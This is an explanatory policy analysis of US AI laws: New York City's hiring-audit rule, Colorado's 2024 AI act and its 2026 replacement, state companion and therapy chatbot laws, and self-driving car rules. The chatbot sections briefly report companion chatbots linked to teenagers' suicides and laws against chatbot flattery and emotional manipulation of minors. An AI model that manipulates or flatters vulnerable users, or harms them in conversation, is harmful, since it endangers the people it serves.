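Most of the employers that answered Consumer Reports said they were outside the law. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. Others posted notices saying that they did not rely solely on software. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the rule also covers software that counts more than any other factor. In the clearest case of withdrawal, the employer, not the vendor, decided to stop using the tools for New York City jobs.

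Vendors have no duties under Local Law 144, but they usually hold the data an audit needs, and some commissioned audits themselves. Within a month of the law taking effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audits, five of them from vendors. A vendor that offers customers a finished audit makes its product easier to buy in New York City. Workday reportedly went further and wrote its own model bill.

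The law gave audit firms a new market. Eticas built software to automate the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Eticas's founder, Galdon Clavell, and lead data scientist, González Sendino, describe weaknesses in the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and measures of bias. They offer their experience to other cities and states that want similar laws. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm also sells these audits, told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

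### Bad design or weak enforcement?

The Comptroller's findings support the view that enforcement failed. DCWP had a workbook, access to technical experts and a list of companies to check, but it still missed most of the potential problems that another agency found in the same material. Complaints can't drive enforcement if the help line sends callers elsewhere. A private right of action might have compensated for a passive agency, as it did under Illinois's biometric privacy law, but Local Law 144 doesn't include one.

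Wright and colleagues put more of the blame on the law's design. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the city does not collect the audits in one place, and an employer that publishes a poor ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue it. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a fine of at most $1,500 a day is the smaller risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

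The two sides also disagree about DCWP's powers. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the agency no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it could have looked for violations without waiting for complaints. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power covers hiring tools, DCWP could take a sample of employers that have published nothing and ask which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

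The answers would largely settle the argument. If most of the sampled employers were covered and had ignored the law, more inspections and fines would help. If most had lawfully given the software's score slightly less weight than another criterion, enforcement could do little until DCWP rewrote its definition. The replies to Consumer Reports make the second result somewhat more likely, but they came from only 26 employers, which had an incentive to say that the law didn't apply.

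## Colorado's AI Act and the states that did not follow it

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered discrimination by software in eight fields, including hiring. It would have required companies to take care to prevent such discrimination, whereas New York City's audit rule only requires employers to publish a test result. Governors and legislators in other states blocked or narrowed similar bills. Colorado repealed its act in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it would have taken effect, and replaced it with a law that relies mostly on notices.

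### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of any of these. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped in making the decision and could change the result.

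The test in Colorado's act was harder to avoid than New York City's, which depends on how much weight an employer gives the software. Even if the software's score counts for less than the interview, it can change who gets the job, so Colorado's act would have covered it.

The act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Since the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for discrimination it never intended. Developers, who make or substantially modify the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or foreseeable risks of it. The law presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they carried out its more specific duties. For deployers, these were to:

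- run a risk management program based on a recognized standard;
- assess each system's impact every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- tell people before using a system to make a decision about them;
- give anyone who got an adverse decision the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

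Developers had to report discrimination and give customers documents on how they had tested a system for it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the yearly assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's act, and individuals had no right to sue under it. That right had been a main obstacle to copying Illinois's biometric privacy law, but it can't explain why other states didn't copy Colorado's act.

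### From a shared project to a lone state

The act grew out of cooperation between legislators in different states. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces it to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers, organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked closely with Connecticut state senator James Maroney. A shared draft can spread quickly, but no state had results from such a law that others could learn from.

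Colorado's bill passed four weeks after its introduction in April 2024. The lobbying register in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the ACLU of Colorado and the teachers' union AFT Colorado as seeking amendments, while Amazon and AARP, which represents older Americans, monitored the bill. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In its *2024 End of Session Report* (2024), the chamber says it won several amendments but still objected to the heavy disclosure duties and the lack of a chance to fix violations. Insurance lobbyists got most of their industry exempted because a 2021 law already regulated insurers' algorithms, according to Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024).

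The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, and some tech companies asked Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed it on May 17 "with reservations". In a letter quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* highlights his request that Congress preempt state laws like this one. Less than a month later, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised businesses to revise the law.

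Connecticut nearly acted before Colorado. Its Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but the House did not take it up after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, told reporters he would veto it, according to Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Senate passed a new version in 2025, again without a House vote. A different Connecticut law, the CART Act, has applied since October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that it requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a role. This duty to inform the public is much easier to meet than a duty to prevent discrimination.

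Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. He argued that it would burden businesses and discourage investment, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination.

A Republican legislator in Texas proposed a bill much like Colorado's, with a duty of care and impact assessments, then replaced it with a narrower one that became law in 2025. The law forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If a hiring tool selected women at half the rate of men, an employer under Colorado's 2024 act would have had to examine the gap and might have had to report it, while in Texas someone would have to show that the company intended it.

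The New York Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in 2026. Passage in one chamber is weak evidence that Colorado's approach is gaining support again, since the Assembly has repeatedly failed to pass the Senate's biometric privacy bills.

### Two years of delay, then a week of lawmaking

Colorado's promised revision took two years. CAID, a group that tracks state AI bills, reports in *State Spotlight* (2026) that legislators dropped an amending bill in 2025 under pressure from the technology industry. That summer, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) reported that Polis might call legislators back to deal with federal budget cuts and have them reconsider the AI act too. They met in August but could agree only to postpone the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

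In October 2025 Polis convened a working group of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. In March 2026 the group unanimously proposed replacing the act. Legislators introduced the resulting bill on May 1 and passed it in both chambers by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, and several Republicans cosponsored it. Legislators cut the period for fixing violations from the 90 days the working group had proposed to 60.

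### What Colorado removed and kept

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI.

| | 2024 act | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI whose output helps in making a decision and could change it | Any software that processes personal data, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
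| Fields | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, except legal services |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Deployers, with an exemption for some small ones | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
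| Public website statement on AI systems and their risks | Developers and most deployers | Removed |
| Developer's documents for customers | Uses, limits, training data, tests for discrimination | Kept, without the tests for discrimination |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | Kept, but a prominent link or posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the software's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
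| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves and followed a recognized risk standard | 60 days after a notice, until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The revision also dropped the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, though Colorado passed a separate chatbot law in the same session. It strengthened human review in one respect, by requiring that the reviewer have the power to override the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the software.

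Under the 2024 act, a Denver warehouse with 200 employees that used software to score job applicants would have had to check every year whether the scores disadvantaged women, and report any discrimination it found. Under the revision, it must post a notice, explain rejections, keep records for three years and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The revision does not require it to test the scores. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law, but she may have a hard time finding evidence of a pattern because companies do not have to look for one.

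The revision helped vendors less than it helped employers. It confirms that vendors can be liable under state discrimination law when customers use their products as intended, and it divides fault between vendor and customer. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other, and advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

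The revision exempts a general-purpose chatbot if its maker does not market or intend it for consequential decisions and has a policy, such as terms of use, that forbids using it for them. The law may still cover an employer that ignores the policy.

Health care providers and federally regulated medical devices have broad exemptions, and insurers kept theirs. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position to carry out the law in its first year. New York City's experience suggests that an agency with so little money and staff will find few violations unless people complain.

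### The lawsuit and the starting date

The revision takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general can't punish violations right away because of a lawsuit against the 2024 act. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes the company's six claims, which fall under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. xAI argued that the act forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also said the act wrote discrimination into law by exempting software used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

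The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that any software will produce some differences between groups, and that deployers, fearing liability, would adjust their systems by race or sex until the differences disappeared. The best reply is that the act covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact and required reasonable care, not equal results. The diversity exemption is harder to defend because it openly treated some race-conscious uses more favorably than others.

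No judge has ruled on these arguments. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and on April 27 a magistrate judge barred Weiser from acting on violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order protects all companies, not just xAI. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting final rules. If Colorado adopted the rules on December 20 and the judge ruled on April 30, companies could not be punished for violations through May 14, 2027.

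The revision dropped the duty of care and the diversity exemption, which were the suit's main targets. The company may amend its complaint to challenge the notices, but courts have often been lenient toward laws that require factual disclosures, as with New York's notice on algorithmic pricing.

Businesses and consumer groups are arguing over the rules, which Weiser must adopt by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for 12 months to comply after the rules are final. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that would not bind it later. Technology and banking groups also objected to the schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer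 Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's revision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. California wrote them under an existing law, so its legislature did not have to pass a Colorado-style act.

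### Compliance costs and moving away

Opponents often said the 2024 act would be expensive, but they had little data. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year, but that estimate was for a similar California rule that applied to larger businesses. For a Colorado company with 50 employees and average pay of $80,000, the same amount would be 0.5 percent of payroll. That is a real expense, but hardly enough to drive most companies out of a state. The estimate does not show what vendors would have spent on testing and documentation.

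The foundation's stronger point is that costs grow as more states pass differing laws. If 20 states each imposed the full $20,000 cost, the same company would pay $400,000, or 10 percent of payroll. But much of the work would carry over from state to state, and the calculation depends on other states following Colorado, which they mostly didn't.

Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules will cost. The criticism is fair, but without that analysis there is also no official figure to support or refute the industry's warnings.

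The act's wording weakens the claim that it would drive companies away. The act applied to anyone "doing business" in Colorado and protected Colorado residents. A Denver startup that moved to Texas but kept its Colorado customers would still have been covered, while one that stayed in Denver and screened only Texans would have owed them no duty of care. Companies therefore had more reason to drop Colorado customers than to move their offices. The Denver chamber's concern about economic development was a forecast, and no company ever had to comply with the act.

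### Breadth, cost and federal pressure

The act's breadth gave many industries a reason to oppose it at once, and each could ask for its own exemption, as insurers did. CAID finds that Colorado's successful AI laws tended to address well-defined harms such as deepfakes. This is consistent with Denford and colleagues' finding that bills to protect individuals pass least often. But the revision still covers seven of the original eight fields, and its definition of software is wider in one way, since it isn't limited to AI. The working group and legislators from both parties accepted that scope once the duties were lighter. Their disagreement in 2024 and 2025 was probably more about the duty to look for and prevent discrimination than about the number of industries covered.

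Fear of costs clearly influenced governors. Polis and Youngkin, who belong to different parties, both cited the effect on business when they explained their decisions. This is the economic competition that Shipan and Volden described. The evidence does not show that the costs were high. Local companies pressed for change, but so did the Consumer Technology Association, a national group, and xAI, which has its headquarters in California.

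Federal pressure came too late to explain most of the stall. Lamont's veto threat, Polis's reservations, Youngkin's veto, the narrowing of the Texas bill and Colorado's first delay all came before President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which criticized Colorado's law. The working group published its proposed replacement for the law 23 days before xAI sued. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention may have made legislators more willing to accept the proposal, but their session was also ending in mid-May and the law was due to take effect on June 30.

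Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 still cited the algorithmic discrimination ban in Colorado's AI Act, two months after the state repealed the act.

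## State laws on companion and therapy chatbots

No other state enacted a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act, but at least 16 states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026 alone. A companion chatbot talks with its user as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character would, and usually remembers earlier conversations. Democrats control eight of the 16 states and Republicans control the other eight. A separate group of laws, which began in Nevada, Utah and Illinois in 2025, restricts chatbots that offer therapy.

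### The two laws of 2025

New York and California passed the laws that most other states built on. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), which defines the chatbots the law covers, and the sections that follow it, as well as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
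| Chatbots covered | Systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Systems that give human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Main exclusions | Customer service, internal business tools, and products mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help | Customer service, productivity tools, video game characters that discuss only the game, simple voice assistants |
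| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone whom the chatbot could mislead; known minors always, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Self-harm | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Prevent such content, refer the user to crisis services, publish the procedure |
| Extra protection for minors | None | Measures against sexual images and suggestions |
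| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher |

New York's definition covers only systems that do all three things on its list, so a company might escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. If a student uses a general-purpose assistant for chemistry homework and then talks to it about a breakup, the assistant is probably a companion chatbot in California, since it can meet a social need. In New York, that would depend on how the assistant behaves and how its maker markets it.

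The self-harm procedures work similarly in both states. Software scans what users write, and if it detects suicidal thoughts, the chatbot refers them to a service such as the 988 crisis line. From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year. Neither law requires a company to alert a parent or have a person read the conversation.

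California's protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, so a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may get the adult version. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the bill's sponsors narrowed it considerably and lost some supporters in the process.

### From two states to at least 16

By July 1, 2026, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, in six Democratic and eight Republican states, according to Tech Policy Press. California and New York passed second, stricter laws in September and October, bringing the number of states with a new law in 2026 to at least 16. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September, and Michigan's Senate had passed one that was still pending in November.

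Other counts are lower because they use a narrower definition. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the two original laws with ten from 2026. Six of the ten come from Democratic states, as in Tech Policy Press' count, but only four come from Republican states (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). The other Republican-state laws in Tech Policy Press' count are probably ones it included as "similar".

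Most bills still failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. Arizona's governor vetoed one, and bills in Maryland and Oklahoma died after passing one chamber. But if 16 of the 37 states enacted a law, more than 40 percent of the states that considered chatbot bills acted within the year.

Legislators could not have learned much from the results of other states' laws. Of the 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force by September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027.

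### What legislators copied

All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, usually against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying online.

The best evidence of copying is the interval between notices. According to the August edition of the tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), 11 of the 12 laws set it at three hours for at least some users. Hawaii instead requires an hourly reminder for minors. No research finding makes three hours an obvious choice, so the 11 legislatures probably did not choose it independently. The tracker's entries for Idaho and Nebraska are identical in every category.

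Some bills copied California's basic approach by way of Oregon's law, which had added tougher protections. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely followed the structure of Oregon's law but were easier on companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could include those that Meta and Google build into their other products. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases to those brought by the attorney general, whereas Oregon lets individuals sue. Five of the six states later enacted a chatbot law, though Nebraska's came from a different bill and legislators could amend the others before passage.

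Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that some of the enacted laws will exempt most of the popular chatbots. Consumer groups circulated a competing template, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products that their makers must design safely.

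The right to sue has spread to more states through chatbot laws than it did through Illinois's biometric law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), individuals can sue under the chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington. One reason may be that a company can avoid most liability under these laws by providing a notice and a referral, while an Illinois employer could owe millions of dollars for fingerprint scans it had already made.

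### Age checks and parental oversight

Tech Policy Press found that Republican-supported bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The difference is less clear among the laws that passed. Most protect users whom the company knows, or has reason to know, are minors. Democratic Colorado and Republican Georgia go further and require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating a user's age, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexual material. According to Inside Privacy (2026), Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require companies to offer parents tools for supervising their children's accounts.

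The two largest Democratic states have since adopted both ideas. California's September law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also requires companies to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

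New York's second law depends even more on knowing a user's age. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, and use of personal information the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. From January 1, 2027, a company may offer these features only after determining that the user is an adult. A user's word is enough to establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

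A company cannot identify minors without checking adults too, so everyone loses some privacy. New York tries to limit this loss by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and to delete the information immediately afterward. Bagchi argues that verifying that a user is a minor always invades privacy. A ranking Republican in the Pennsylvania House also criticized that chamber's bill as invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

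### Why these laws spread easily

The harm was easy to understand, and legislators learned of it through the cases of individual children. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot made by Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters. Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Juliana Montoya died by suicide at 13 after using Character.AI, and her mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached legislators in Colorado. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots.

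The basic duties also cost little to meet, and large companies could support them. OpenAI backed even California's stricter 2026 law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Colorado's AI act, by contrast, had imposed testing and reporting duties on companies in eight fields.

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. Tech Policy Press suggests that this may have reduced the order's chilling effect on such bills, but thinks the subject would probably have attracted legislators anyway. The first two laws came before the order, so the exemption cannot explain them. The child safety exemption also doesn't cover notices to adults or limits on therapy for adults.

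### Bans on AI therapy

Nevada restricted AI therapy in June 2025, two months before Illinois, which several news reports called the first state to ban it. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed on August 1, 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. According to Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), AI may do administrative work and give "supplementary support" without a professional's involvement, but may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The blogger levon003 (2025) points out in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that the law exempts peer support and religious counseling.

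Utah's 2025 law allows therapy chatbots but requires them to remind users that they are talking to a machine. It also restricts advertising during conversations and the sharing of chat logs with advertisers, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Tobey and colleagues count five more states with laws aimed only at mental health chatbots: Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Not all of these laws are bans; Tennessee's, for example, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

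State representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois act, argued that the state could not let "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability" replace its mental health system. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI therapy, told the Daily Herald that marketing chatbots as "licensed" therapists was plainly deceptive. Critics reply that many people cannot get a human therapist. *AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, says the bans endanger lives during a shortage of mental health workers. AEI, a conservative think tank, points out that the governor said the law would also protect Illinois therapists' jobs.

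That motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that a ban protects patients better than Utah's notices do. Neither side has counted the people therapy chatbots helped or harmed in Illinois before and after the law.

### Withdrawing, relabelling or carrying on

Ash, an app that advertised itself as the "first AI designed for therapy", gave the clearest statement of withdrawal. It stopped people in Illinois from creating a profile and told them, in a message quoted by AEI, that the state was still working out its policies on such services and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois". In the message, the company presented this as a pause and did not say it was moving its business to another state.

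An app that calls itself a wellness product faces fewer rules. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that the Illinois law does not ban wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm, so Calm had no need to leave the state. The federal Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices but not health chatbots that present themselves as wellness tools, according to law professor Sara Gerke in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*. A therapy app therefore has a reason to remove the word "therapy" from its description while keeping the same conversations.

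The incentive to relabel a product is clearer than the evidence that any company has done so. Companies have no reason to announce the change, and proving it would require comparing earlier and later versions of an app store listing and checking whether the chatbot itself had changed. A new label might not be enough to comply with the Illinois act, which forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. But a supportive conversation is hard to distinguish from a therapeutic one, and Gerke doubts that the maximum fine of $10,000 will deter large companies.

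General-purpose chatbots do not claim to be therapists, and people can still ask them for help under the ban, as Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* argues. Someone Ash turns away can describe the same problem to ChatGPT. The law may therefore have removed a product designed for mental health while leaving general-purpose chatbots available.

Some companion chatbot companies made larger changes than any state required at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported in early 2026 that Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their chatbots. Character.AI was then settling lawsuits brought by families, and most of the state laws did not yet exist, so the lawsuits are a more likely cause than the laws.

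### How blocking by location works, and where it leaks

An app or website usually estimates a user's location from their IP address, using commercial databases that match blocks of addresses to cities and states. The app checks the location when someone signs up or opens it, and shows a refusal message if the result is Illinois. It can also request the phone's GPS location or check the billing address for a payment card.

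Each method can get a user's location wrong. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the app receives the server's IP address instead of the user's. Mobile carriers may also route a customer's connection through another state. A payment card's billing address may not be where the user is. If an app checks location only at sign-up, a Chicagoan who creates an account while visiting Indiana can keep using the app at home.

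An app that tries to block users in one state can miss some of them and block people elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical app has 100,000 users, 4,000 of them in Illinois. If its location database places 5 percent of the Illinois users in other states and 1 percent of everyone else in Illinois, the app would let through 200 people in Illinois and wrongly block 960 elsewhere. About one in five of the people it blocked would be outside Illinois. Using satellite positions would reduce both errors, but a mental health app would then be collecting its users' exact locations.

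New York's second chatbot law covers only users who are physically in the state, including visitors, so a Brooklyn teenager loses its protection while on vacation in New Jersey. If the same teenager is at home but uses a VPN that makes them appear to be in New Jersey, the law still covers the conversation. The law requires age checks to guard reasonably against circumvention but sets no similar standard for location checks. A company could avoid the problem by applying New York's limits to minors everywhere.

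### Definitions that catch too much or too little

R Street mainly objects that legislators wrote the companion laws with text chatbots in mind. It warns that bills in Washington, Oregon and Pennsylvania could interrupt AI that helps people hear or think in real time, and that repeated notices will annoy users as cookie pop-ups do. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. California exempts customer service chatbots, but a concierge that is friendly and remembers returning guests might also meet their "social needs".

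The exclusions resolve part of this. A hearing aid that only amplifies or transcribes speech doesn't hold a conversation, so it would not fit California's definition. A talking memory aid for someone with dementia is a harder case, because it may well remember the user and discuss personal matters. In New York, this user would get a notice at the start of the day and another every three hours. The notices are a small burden for most people but might confuse someone with dementia. R Street would rather rely on existing consumer protection law, which eight states used to sue OpenAI in October 2026. Such suits usually come after someone has been hurt, whereas the chatbot laws require a crisis procedure in advance.

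Child-safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that exemptions for chatbots inside other services leave the most popular products uncovered. New York's second law responds by covering any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, and it exempts a product sold for research or customer service only if the product cannot discuss anything else.

The broader definition brings back the critics' problem. A language-learning app might have a character who tells a 16-year-old, in French, that she is a baker in Lyon and loves opera. This could violate the ban on suggesting that a chatbot is a human character, and praising the student's accent could count as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law lets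 the attorney general write rules that could settle such cases, but does not require those rules before it takes effect on January 1.

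## Self-driving cars, delivery robots and state laws that overrule cities

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether restrictions make vendors relocate, because officials and reporters can see where the cars operate, whereas a chatbot company can only estimate where its users are. The clearest case came in December 2016, when Uber trucked its test cars out of California.

### Uber's move to Arizona

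In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Somerville and Sage (2016) explain in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that the state defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars needed constant monitoring by a person and so fell outside the definition. After a week of legal threats, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars on December 21. The cars left for Arizona the next day.

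Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber. According to *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016), he promoted Arizona on social media on the day of the revocation and again the next day. The state required no special permit and registered self-driving cars like any others.

The evidence that Uber relocated is unusually strong, because it stopped testing in one state and moved to Arizona within days, and both the company and the governor said so publicly. Still, Uber might eventually have tested in Arizona anyway. Fortune (2016) reports that Uber had formed a research partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015, the year Ducey signed an order allowing self-driving tests.

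The permit rule didn't drive the industry away. The California DMV said at the time that 20 companies already held the permit. Uber obtained one in March 2017, less than three months after its test cars left California's roads, and brought a few cars back to San Francisco while keeping its program in Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, concluded in 2019 that the person monitoring the car had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its monitors and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

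Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona program that May. The state did not tighten its rules for other companies. Ducey left in force an order he had signed on March 1, which let companies run cars with nobody inside if they certified that the cars could obey traffic laws. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had been testing in Arizona before Uber's trucks arrived. It began charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018.

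California's rules might not have prevented the crash, since the state also allowed tests with a human monitor and Uber had a permit there by then. But California required companies to report crashes and how often a person had to take over from the software. Arizona did not, so its officials had little warning of how Uber's cars were performing.

### Where driverless taxis run in 2026

Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At least 11 of these are in six states: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego in California; Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida; Austin and San Antonio in Texas; Phoenix; Denver; and Nashville. Tesla runs a competing service, so Waymo's service areas are only part of the industry's.

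Permissive state laws alone do not explain where Waymo operates. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* counts 26 states that allowed full deployment in April 2026. Waymo would be in only ten states even if its other four areas were each in a different state, so at least 16 permissive states have no Waymo service.

Restrictive rules keep companies out. Washington, D.C., does not allow autonomous vehicles to operate without a driver. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that companies are trying to enter places where they lack approval, which suggests that the law, not weak demand, is stopping them there.

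Weather probably influenced the order in which Waymo entered cities, since ten of the 11 areas get little or no snow. But Denver gets plenty, and robotaxis were already being tested on Minneapolis streets by July 2026.

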